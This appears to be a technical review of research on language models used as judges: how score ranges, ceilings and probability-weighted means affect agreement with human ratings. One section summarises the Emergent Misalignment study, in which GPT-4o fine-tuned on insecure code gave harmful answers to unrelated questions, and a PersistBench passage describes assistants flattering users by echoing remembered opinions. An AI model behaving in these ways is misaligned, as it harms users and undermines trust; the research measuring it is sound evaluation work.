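The favored number is often just below the top of the scale. GPT-4 gave translations a 95 about six times as often as a 100, and the tuned models that Sato and colleagues tested favored 8 on a scale that went up to 9. Small flaws in many of those translations may explain this, but Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using a balanced set in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*.

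They studied the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician uses the drawing to screen for cognitive impairment. Scores run from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). The researchers took 100 drawings for each score from 1 to 5, and all 97 drawings with a score of 0, from a large American study of older people. Between March and May 2026, they had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score the drawings at a temperature of 0. For comparison, they trained image-recognition models on other drawings from the same study.

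The judges overused 1 and 4, the scores next to the ends of the scale, more than they overused the middle scores. Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 and a 0 to only 34. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22. Gemini gave a 5 to just three of them. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

GPT-5 still came within one point of the human score on 92% of the balanced set, about the same as the best trained model (91%). Unlike the 92% in the invented example, this figure reflects some ability, because a judge that gave every drawing a 2 would come within one point on only about half of a balanced set. But the figure doesn't show that GPT-5 missed most of the 0s and 5s.

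Any imperfect judge will make some errors towards the middle, because it can only misgrade a 0 by scoring it too high and a 5 by scoring it too low. The best trained model made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, while GPT-5 did so on 34.0%. Part of that gap may exist because GPT-5 was less accurate overall, with an average error of 0.67 points compared with 0.52 for the trained model.

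Zhang and colleagues give another argument that GPT-5 holds back from extreme scores. It gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings with a human score of 4, so it was capable of giving the top score. But it gave fewer 5s to the drawings that deserved them, which suggests that it could hardly tell a 4 from a 5. The argument works better at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that deserved one and to only two of the 100 that deserved a 1. It could distinguish the two groups to some extent, but its standard for a 0 was too strict.

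The researchers then tested whether the cause was that GPT-5 lacked a clear idea of each level. They added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score. GPT-5 then scored 52% of true 5s correctly, up from 22%, and its average error fell to 0.56 points. Its accuracy on true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%.

Medical language might also have made GPT-5 cautious, so the researchers removed the clinical terms and presented the task as a check of image quality. The average error rose to 0.82 points, and GPT-5 scored only 5% of the true 5s correctly, which counts against caution about medical judgments as the cause. But the new prompt also left out an instruction to use the study's published scoring criteria, so GPT-5 may have lost useful information along with the medical framing.

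Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models and not caused by the prompt. Their results support this better for 0s than for 5s. The original rubric described a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction of the clock task", which leaves the boundary vague. Adding examples more than doubled the share of correct 5s, so this vagueness probably caused much of the problem with 5s. Examples helped much less with 0s, which the rubric already described fairly clearly ("not recognizable as a clock").

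Essay scoring provides a second, weaker case. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B, an open model, score 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. The model scored five traits, such as organization and grammar, from 0 to 6. Its scores stayed near the middle of the range and tended to be somewhat too generous. Human scores for the same essays covered the whole range, so similar quality is an unlikely explanation for the model's narrow scoring. The sample is small, and the researchers assigned the human trait scores themselves.

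Human raters also avoid extreme scores, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that preference tuning passes this tendency on to language models. Sato and colleagues ran the closest test so far, but they treated instruction tuning and preference tuning as one step and did not balance their translations by human score. A more direct test would have the same model score a balanced set of answers before tuning, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the lowest and highest scores should become rarer after preference tuning.

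## What changes when the scale runs to 5, 10 or 100

If the scale affected only how a judge reported its assessment of an answer, moving from a 0-to-5 scale to a 0-to-100 scale would multiply its scores by 20, apart from small rounding differences. For example, a judge that would rate an answer 3.4 if it could use any number would give it a 3 on a whole-number 0-to-5 scale and a 7 on a whole-number 0-to-10 scale, which converts back to 3.5.

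If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of one point on the 0-to-5 scale, rounding alone would lower the ICC between these two sets of scores to about 0.95. With a standard deviation of half a point, it would lower the ICC to about 0.83. An ICC well below the value expected from rounding means that the range affects the judgment or that the judge's scores vary from run to run anyway.

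### Whether a judge repeats its judgment on another scale

In January 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues had six judges score 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. For two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and SummEval, they scored overall quality. For the other four, they scored something narrower: how similar two sentences are in meaning (STS-B), how toxic a text is (ToxiGen), how sound a decision in a moral dilemma is (MoralChoice) and whether an answer avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

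The researchers allowed fractional scores on every scale so that changing the range would not change the number of available scores. But the prompts printed in the paper mention decimals only for MT-Bench and SummEval. On the other benchmarks, the judges may have used only whole numbers, which would give them six possible scores on the 0 to 5 scale and 101 on the 0 to 100 scale.

On the narrower tasks, the judges' scores were mostly consistent across scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) across the three scales was 0.958 on MoralChoice, 0.949 on ToxiGen and about 0.94 on STS-B. On MT-Bench it was only 0.740, with 0.868 for Llama and 0.479 for Mistral. The spread between judges was similar on SummEval, from 0.597 for Mistral to 0.895 for Gemini. Rounding probably doesn't explain the lower consistency on MT-Bench and SummEval, because they are the two benchmarks whose prompts invited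 decimals.

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that on ambiguous tasks the scale can change how a judge applies the rubric. That may be right, but the judges ran at a temperature of 1, so two runs on the same scale would also have differed. The comparison needs the ICC between two runs with an identical prompt as a baseline. If Mistral's scores on MT-Bench had an ICC of 0.5 between such runs, its 0.479 across scales would be almost no evidence that the range affected its scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses a similar baseline for reversed scales, measuring a judge's sensitivity to the scale's direction relative to its repeatability.

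An older experiment, *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), did measure both kinds of consistency. It tested GPT-3.5 and four open models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Tulu 2, Zephyr and Mistral) on 1,000 items for each of four criteria: harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The judges used a 1-to-5 scale, a 1-to-10 scale, five verbal options from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. The paper measures consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

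Scores on the two numerical scales agreed better with each other than the 1-to-5 scores did with the verbal options, even though there were also five verbal options. So the form of the options mattered more than their number. The yes-or-no verdicts agreed poorly with the 1-to-10 scores on every criterion. Some of that disagreement was inevitable, because two options can't reproduce ten levels.

Mistral was the most consistent judge when given the same prompt repeatedly. It was also the most consistent across scales, except on helpfulness, where GPT-3.5 did about as well. We would expect this if much of the disagreement between scales were ordinary run-to-run variation. All five judges are now obsolete, but disagreement between scales still has to be compared with run-to-run variation in newer ones.

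Whatever its cause, low consistency can make dashboards that track scores over time misleading. Sunkavalli lists these dashboards among the uses where the absolute level matters. If a team changes its scale halfway through the year and multiplies the old scores to fit the new one, the line can jump even though the answers are no better or worse.

### The case for 0 to 5

The scales are not fully interchangeable, so Li, Zhao and colleagues tested which one brings judges' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales. Their sessions were about a week or more apart so that they would not remember their earlier scores. The researchers averaged the twelve human scores for each item, did the same with the six judges' scores, and computed the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages.

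| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Human and judge scores agreed best on the 0-to-5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. They agreed best on 0 to 100 for STS-B and on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench. Agreement was worst on the 0-to-10 scale overall and on every benchmark except MT-Bench. The average gap between human and judge scores across all 150 items gave the same order: 11.1% of the range on 0 to 5, 11.5% on 0 to 100 and 12.2% on 0 to 10.

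The overall figures are much higher than those for SummEval, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench because combining very different items raises the ICC. Li, Zhao and colleagues call a related effect a "reliability illusion". On the 0-to-5 scale, the six judges' average score had a reliability of 0.944 over all 150 items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval.

The best scale also varied by judge. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed best with the human scores on 0 to 5. Llama did equally well on 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 (0.744 on both). Gemini did better on 0 to 100 by a negligible 0.002, while Mistral did clearly better on 0 to 100 (0.643) than on 0 to 5 (0.596). The 0-to-10 scale was the worst for every judge except DeepSeek.

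The six results are weaker evidence against the 0-to-10 scale than they seem, because they are not independent. The researchers compared every judge with the same human scores, and the humans changed scale too. If something went wrong with the humans' 0-to-10 scores, agreement would fall for all the judges at once.

| ICC | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve humans (reliability) | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
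| Average of the six judges (reliability) | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Agreement among the six men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Agreement among the six women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Judges compared with the men | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Judges compared with the women | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

The human scores were least reliable on 0 to 10, which is where the judges agreed best with one another. The difference of 0.016 from the 0-to-5 scale looks trivial, but these are reliabilities for an average of twelve people, and averaging hides a lot of disagreement. If *R* is the reliability of an average of *k* raters, the reliability of one rater is

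$$\mathrm{ICC}_1=\frac{R}{k-(k-1)R}$$

For the 0-to-5 scale, this gives 0.957 / (12 − 11 × 0.957), or about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.57 for 0 to 10 and 0.63 for 0 to 100, so a typical student was noticeably less reliable on the 0-to-10 scale.

Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the judges' agreement with the women by 0.026 and with the men by 0.088. The judges' scores were the same in both comparisons, so the larger drop for men must come from the men's scores. There were only six men, so one or two who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused it, and the result is not evidence about men in general.

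Random disagreement among the students can't explain the whole dip, though. Averaging twelve people's scores removes most of it, and the slightly lower reliability of the human average would account for less than 0.01 of the 0.048 fall in overall ICC. The rest requires a systematic change, such as students or judges using a different part of the range on the 0-to-10 scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues could test which group caused it with the data they already have, by converting all scores to one range and comparing each set of judge scores with all three sets of human scores. If the human scores caused the dip, it would appear in every comparison that used the 0-to-10 human scores, whichever scale the judges had used.

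The size of the differences is also uncertain, because the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for them. A standard approximation for correlations, applied to 150 items, gives overlapping 95% intervals of about 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0-to-5 result and 0.74 to 0.85 for the 0-to-10 result. A test that accounted for both results coming from the same items would be more sensitive and might find a real difference. The gap of 0.013 between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 results is too small to support a preference for either scale. For a single benchmark with 25 items, the intervals are very wide (0.23 to 0.79 for MT-Bench on 0 to 10), so the exceptions may be due to chance.

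In another experiment in the paper, Llama and Gemini scored the items at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the order of the scales is relatively stable, and 0 to 5 came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons. But on the 0-to-100 scale, Gemini's agreement with the human scores was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at a temperature of 1. That difference of 0.08, with the scale unchanged, is larger than the difference between the best and worst scales in the main result. The average of six judges should be steadier than Gemini alone, but the paper doesn't report how much steadier.

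### When the human scores stay fixed

Other researchers changed only the judge's scale and kept the same human scores, which removes the main ambiguity. Their results don't support a single best range.

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries on scales of 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. To reduce ties, they also tried two ways of adding steps to the 1-to-5 scale. In one, GPT-4 could call a score "strong" or "weak", which added or subtracted 0.33. In the other, it wrote the resulting decimal itself. The table gives the average Kendall correlation with the expert scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

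| Scale | One score at temperature 0 | Average of ten scores at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5 with "strong" or "weak" | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5 in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single scores, the 1 to 10 scale did best and the plain 1 to 5 scale did worst. Accuracy fell only when the range widened from 10 to 100, so this work only partly supports the claim Sato and colleagues cite it for, that a wider range lowers accuracy. The best scale also depended on the criterion. GPT-4 was best at ranking summaries for coherence on the 1 to 100 scale (0.463), but for relevance it reached only 0.339 on that scale, compared with 0.462 on 1 to 10.

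Averaging ten scores nearly removed the differences between the scales. The plain 1-to-5 scale gained most. That makes sense if its main weakness was ties, because an average of ten whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take 41 different values. The finer scales had fewer ties to remove, and they lost accuracy. The two columns also differ in temperature, so the averages don't isolate the effect of having more steps.

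SummEval is also one of the benchmarks where Li, Zhao and colleagues found 0 to 10 to be the worst scale. The two experiments used different judges, prompts and measures of agreement, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. GPT-4's success with 1 to 10 still shows that a ten-point scale can work for a judge.

Sato and colleagues compared scales of 1 to 5, 0 to 9 and 1 to 100 using the tuned models from their work on clustering. On English-to-German translations, Gemma did best on the 1 to 100 scale, with a Pearson correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.08 on 0 to 9. Llama and Qwen did best on 0 to 9. The results were different for English grammar corrections.

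| Judge | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | Accuracy, 0 to 9 | Accuracy, 1 to 100 | Kurtosis, 1 to 5 | Kurtosis, 0 to 9 | Kurtosis, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 |

Changing the score range was the most promising remedy for clustering that Sato and colleagues tried, so they recommend tuning it. The accuracy figures give some support to this advice. With 3,377 corrections, each correlation varies by about 0.015 by chance, so Mistral's rise from 0.25 to 0.33 is probably real, but Gemma's three results are too close to tell apart.

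The link between clustering and accuracy is weaker. Mistral's scores were far more sharply peaked on 1 to 100 than on 1 to 5, yet the two scales were equally accurate, so a range can help for reasons other than spreading the scores out. Anyone who tunes the range should choose it on one set of human-scored answers and check it on another, because the best of three noisy results will usually look better than it is.

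### More steps or different numbers

Moving from a 0 to 5 scale to a 0 to 100 scale adds possible scores and also changes the numbers themselves. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) uses four scales that can separate these effects. Two have seven levels (1 to 7 and −3 to 3), and two have 101 (0 to 100, and 0 to 1 with two decimal places).

Their ten judges were much newer than those in the earlier experiments: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss 120b, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3. The study, published in October 2026, had them rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten members of the public had already rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence on the same scale. The researchers tested each model on each scale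 with three prompts of increasing detail, then converted every score to the 1-to-7 range.

| Judge's scale | Levels | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity | Average size of bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 101 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The two 101-level scales gave almost identical results, although one runs to 1 and the other to 100. The two seven-level scales also matched on sentiment. So apart from the toxicity scores on −3 to 3, the results depended on the number of levels and hardly at all on the particular numbers. The finer scales were more accurate, the opposite of what the January results for 0 to 5 suggest.

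Rounding probably explains most of the 0-to-100 scale's advantage. The human score for a sentence is an average over ten or fifteen people, so it usually falls between two whole numbers, and even the closest whole number can be off by up to half a point. If the errors on the 0-to-100 scale are the judges' true errors and follow a bell curve, rounding those judgments to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would raise the average error from 0.33 to about 0.40 on sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 on toxicity. The observed errors on the 1-to-7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. A finer scale therefore gives more accurate scores, but there is little sign here that it changes how the judge assesses the sentences.

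The exception is the −3-to-3 scale for toxicity, where the judges overrated the sentences by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated 0 as "neutral". That is correct on a sentiment scale, where a neutral sentence belongs in the middle, but a harmless sentence should get the lowest toxicity score, −3. A 0 converts to a 4, which the human raters' instructions define as "moderately toxic".

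The results fit this explanation. The −3 to 3 scale did no harm on sentiment, and the problem shrank when longer prompts described what each number meant. The largest error of any design, 0.76 points, came from Claude Sonnet 5 using this scale with the shortest prompt. On the other three scales, the same model's average bias for toxicity was only 0.06. Changing the scale alone could shift a toxicity judge's average score by up to 0.93 points, but among the other three scales the average shift was only 0.07.

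The scale also affected which judge ranked best. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-level scales but between eighth and tenth when the scale ran from 0 to 100. The drop in rank exaggerates the change, because all the sentiment judges agreed closely with the human scores and small differences could reorder them.

These results are encouraging for current judges because the choice among ordinary scales made little difference. But the judges were rating single sentences for sentiment or toxicity, which resembles the narrow tasks on which the January judges were already consistent. Nobody has run an equally careful comparison of current judges on long open-ended answers, where the older judges had the most trouble.

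### How the ends of a scale can look like bias

Every scale has a highest and a lowest score, and both can hide differences between answers. If a judge gives a good answer a 5 out of 5, a better answer can only get another 5. Adding decimals or more levels below the top doesn't separate them, because both already have the highest score.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges scored answers from 1 to 5. Answers that were correct according to the benchmarks averaged 3.91 when the judges had to work out the right answer themselves and 4.90 when the prompt supplied it. With the right answer supplied, anything else that might raise their scores could add at most 0.10 points on average. If the judges gave only whole numbers, at least 90% of those scores were 5s.

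The limits of the scale can also make an audit show a bias that doesn't exist. In an audit, a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the answer's author, and measures how the scores move. Suppose the change only adds noise, so that a third of scores rise by a point, a third fall by a point and the rest stay the same. On a 5-point scale, answers that started at 4 show no average change. Answers that started at 5 can't rise, but a third still fall, so their average drops by 0.33 points. A researcher who audited mostly excellent answers would wrongly conclude that the change makes the judge harsher, while one who audited mostly terrible answers would wrongly conclude that it makes the judge more lenient.

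The top of the scale can also distort comparisons between groups. If an added sentence would raise every score by half a point but the scale stops at 5, a group of answers averaging 3.5 would rise to about 4, while a group in which every answer scores 4.8 could gain only 0.2. The judge would seem to reward the sentence more in the first group, although it treated both alike.

A researcher can check for this by looking at answers that start well away from the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how earlier scores influence a judge, did so on a 5-point scale after finding that scores tended to drop from one condition to another. The drops were larger near the top, as you'd expect from a ceiling. For each point further from 5, the average change was 0.21 points less negative (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). But among the 60 results away from the ceiling, 50 still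 showed a drop, and the average drop was 0.23 points. The ceiling may have exaggerated the effect near the top of the scale, but it can't account for the drops elsewhere.

Averaging creates a subtler version of the problem. Ten human ratings average 7 out of 7 only if all ten people give a 7, and no sentence in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data reached that average. As examples of the top score, they accepted any sentence that averaged at least 6.7. A judge that gives such a sentence a 7 will appear to overrate it by up to 0.3 points, even if most raters also gave it a 7. A judge that gives the lowest score to a sentence at the bottom of the scale would likewise appear too harsh.

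Many evaluators reduce the score to a pass or a fail, which makes the cutoff more important than the number of points on the scale. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by agreeing with an opinion the user once expressed. A judge scores each response from 1 to 5 for how badly the stored memories distorted it, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure, so only the boundary between 2 and 3 affects the result. A separate test of whether assistants use helpful memories has a 3-point scale, on which a 2 or a 3 counts as a failure.

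With a cutoff like this, converting scores to another range can change which responses pass. The middle of a 1-to-5 scale is 3, but the middle of a 1-to-10 scale is 5.5, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't give. A response that would have failed with a 3 has to get a 5 or a 6 instead, and some of those responses would pass if the cutoff were 6.

A failure rate can barely distinguish models that fail almost every time, even if some distort their answers far more than others. In PersistBench, the median failure rate across 18 models was 53% for memories that intruded on unrelated topics and 97% for undue agreement with the user, so half the models failed at least 97% of the time on the latter. These high rates are unsurprising because PersistBench deliberately searched for cases that would trigger the failures. The average of the 1-to-5 scores could still show which models distort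 their answers more, provided the judge doesn't give nearly all of the failures a 5.

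## Reading the whole score distribution and correcting it

Adding levels to a scale is one way to separate answers that would otherwise tie. An evaluator can also leave the scale alone and use the probabilities behind the printed score. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the judge gives the score *y*, the probability-weighted score is

$$\bar{s}=\sum_{y} y\,p(y)$$

where the sum covers every score on the scale and the probabilities add up to 1.

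Suppose a judge scores two answers, A and B, from 1 to 10. For answer A, it assigns a 20% probability to 7, 70% to 8 and 10% to 9, so the mean is 0.2 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.9. For answer B, it assigns 5% to 7, 60% to 8 and 35% to 9, so the mean is 8.3. Software that keeps only the most likely score reports 8 for both answers, even though B's mean is 0.4 points higher.

### From G-Eval to the judgment distribution

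Liu and colleagues used this formula in G-Eval in 2023. Their judge first writes a list of evaluation steps from the task description and the criterion. It is then given those steps and the text in a grading prompt, and fills in a form with its score. They couldn't read GPT-4's probabilities, so they drew 20 scores for each text and used how often each score came up. That is enough for a pair like A and B, because B's average would be higher than A's about 98% of the time with 20 draws each, compared with 92% with ten. With a single draw each, B would score higher only 43.5% of the time, and the other results would be ties or the wrong order.

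Ties made it hard for Liu and colleagues to tell whether the weighting had improved accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (March 2025) tested this more directly. Its judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, all released in 2024, which scored answers from 1 to 9. The main test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Each judge scored the two answers separately and earned one point if the better answer scored higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The table shows the percentage of points each judge earned, with and without a written explanation before the score.

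| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Most likely score, no explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

The mean did better than the most likely score for every judge, with or without an explanation. Across all the paper's tests, which also include MT-Bench and prompts that show two answers at once, the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. For single answers, it did better in 33 of 40.

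Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers without an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs. The mean favored the better answer in 72% of those pairs, compared with the 50% credit given for a tie. That adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4-point gain. For Llama, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs and the mean was right on 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points. So the mean seldom improved on the most likely score when that score had already picked a winner. In the tied pairs, the judge's probabilities contained information that the printed score left out.

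A finer scale reduced ties between GPT-4o's mean scores but not between its most likely scores. When the scale went from 9 levels to 99, the most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%. The paper also reports that GPT-4o tended to give multiples of five on the longer scale, which would leave many of the extra levels unused. Means rounded to the nearest whole number tied on only 3% of pairs on the 99-level scale, down from 16% on the 9-level one.

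The researchers also tried other summaries of the distribution, including the first percentile, which gives an answer a low score if the judge puts even a 1% probability on that score. For Llama on MT-Bench, the first percentile got 79.2% right, compared with 73.9% for the median and 81.5% for the mean. The small probabilities far from the most likely score therefore carried useful information, probably about flaws that the judge detected only weakly. Subtracting a penalty for this downside risk from the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point, which is too little to justify a more complicated score in most cases.

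### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested their TrustJudge method in September 2025 by checking whether a judge's scores agreed with its own comparisons. Let *S_x* and *S_y* be the scores of two answers, and let *C* be 1 if the judge prefers *x* in a direct comparison, −1 if it prefers *y* and 0 if it calls a tie. Their conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which

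$$\mathrm{sgn}(S_x-S_y)\neq C$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. They used about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The table compares whole-number scores from 1 to 5, a weighted score in the style of G-Eval, and TrustJudge, which takes the mean on a finer scale.

| Judge | Whole-number scores | G-Eval weighting | TrustJudge |
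|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

TrustJudge had the fewest conflicts with all four judges, but the older G-Eval weighting achieved between 74% and 95% of the same reduction. TrustJudge lowered conflicts by a further 1.6 points for Llama 8B and by less than a point for the others. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B as judges, TrustJudge had the fewest conflicts in only three of eight categories (coding, reasoning and writing). G-Eval weighting had the fewest in four, and plain whole numbers were slightly ahead in mathematics.

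Taking the mean also lowers the conflict ratio simply by breaking ties, even if the judgments are no better. Tied scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would remove half of these conflicts on average. A fair test would therefore compare the mean with random tie-breaking, which the paper's baselines don't include. The RewardBench results partly make up for this, since the means there broke ties correctly about 70% of the time.

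Wang and colleagues also checked which method's scores were closer to reference scores verified by people. Compared with whole-number scores on the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's scores were closer in 50.3% of cases with GPT-4o as the judge, 51.8% with Llama 70B and only 45.4% with Llama 3B. On a 100-point scale, they were closer in 51.9% to 54.7% of cases with the Llama judges and 55.6% with GPT-4o. TrustJudge made the scores more consistent with the judge's comparisons, but only slightly closer to the human-verified ones.

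The TrustJudge paper also trained two small models on preferences derived from the judge's scores, then measured how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a fixed opponent's. According to the paper's text, TrustJudge gave Llama a 16.21-point gain over 5-point scoring, but in the paper's table that is the gain over Llama before preference training. Llama won 20.93% of the time when trained with 5-point scoring and 24.16% with TrustJudge, so the change in scoring method added about three points. The gain for the second model, Qwen2.5 7B, was 3.7 points.

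Anyone implementing TrustJudge should check the arithmetic, because the printed formula doesn't match the description. Wang and colleagues say they convert the probabilities to logits, the raw values from which a model computes probabilities, and then normalize them. But the formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves:

$$\text{weight of } y=\frac{e^{p(y)}}{\sum_{k}e^{p(k)}}$$

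A score with zero probability still gets a weight, because *e*⁰ is 1. On a 1-to-10 scale, this would give answers A and B means of 5.79 and 5.82 instead of 7.9 and 8.3. Dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities avoids the problem. The printed formula for converting the fine scale back to the original range also lacks an offset, so a 100 on a 1-to-100 scale becomes 4.04 on the 1-to-5 scale instead of 5. That error wouldn't change the order of the answers, but it could change which ones reach a pass mark.

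### A weighted judge for misaligned answers

Safety researchers also use the weighted score. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions. They call this spread from a narrow task to general behavior emergent misalignment. To measure it, they had a separate GPT-4o judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values. They took the probability-weighted mean of the judge's possible scores and counted answers with a mean below 30 as misaligned. Later studies of emergent misalignment have used similar judges.

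When a cutoff is used, the choice between the mean and the most likely score can change how an answer is classified. Suppose the judge puts 70% probability on 10 and 30% on 80 for a sarcastic answer. The answer would count as misaligned under the most likely score, which is 10, but not under the mean, which is 31. An answer with all its probability on 31 would have the same mean, so the mean alone doesn't show whether the judge's probability was split. If many answers have split scores like this, researchers should report the misalignment rate under both scoring methods or have people read those answers.

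### What the mean leaves in place

Taking the mean doesn't remove a judge's bias toward certain numbers, because the bias already affects the probabilities. Suppose a judge without this bias would give one answer a 40% chance of a 7, 50% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, for a mean of 7.7. It would give another answer a 60% chance of a 7 and 40% of a 9, for a mean of 7.8. A judge whose bias triples the weight of every 8 would raise the first mean to 7.85 and leave the second at 7.8. This would reverse the order of the answers, and averaging over more runs wouldn't restore it.

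### Correcting for the numbers a judge favors

In August 2026, Asato and colleagues tested whether a judge's habits in picking random numbers could be used to correct its scores. They had ChatGPT-o3 write 100 versions of a simple request for a random whole number within the scale range and kept the ten that were easiest for the model to predict. They gave the judge each request, read its probability for every number on the scale, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and averaged them across the ten requests to get a distribution *P_random*(*y*).

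The correction for each number is the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between this distribution and a uniform one that gives every number the same probability *U*:

$$B(y)=\log U-\log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

When the judge grades an answer, the software adds λ*B*(*y*) to the logit for each score *y*, then converts the logits back to probabilities. This is equivalent to dividing each probability by *P_random*(*y*) raised to the power λ and rescaling. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction, from no change at 0 to division by *P_random*(*y*) itself at 1. The software then takes the mean of the corrected distribution.

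Suppose the judge, when scoring answers A and B, is three times as likely to pick 8 as any other number from 1 to 10. The means then change as follows.

| Strength λ | Mean for answer A | Mean for answer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.90 | 8.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.86 | 8.40 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 7.81 | 8.50 | 0.69 |

Removing the habit separates the answers further, because the shared preference for 8 had been pulling both means towards it.

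Asato and colleagues tried the request for a random number both alone and after the grading instructions, in case the judge's tendencies depend on the task. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks: rating the helpfulness of chat answers (0 to 4), the coherence of SummEval summaries (1 to 5), and the similarity and the relatedness of two sentences (both 0 to 5).

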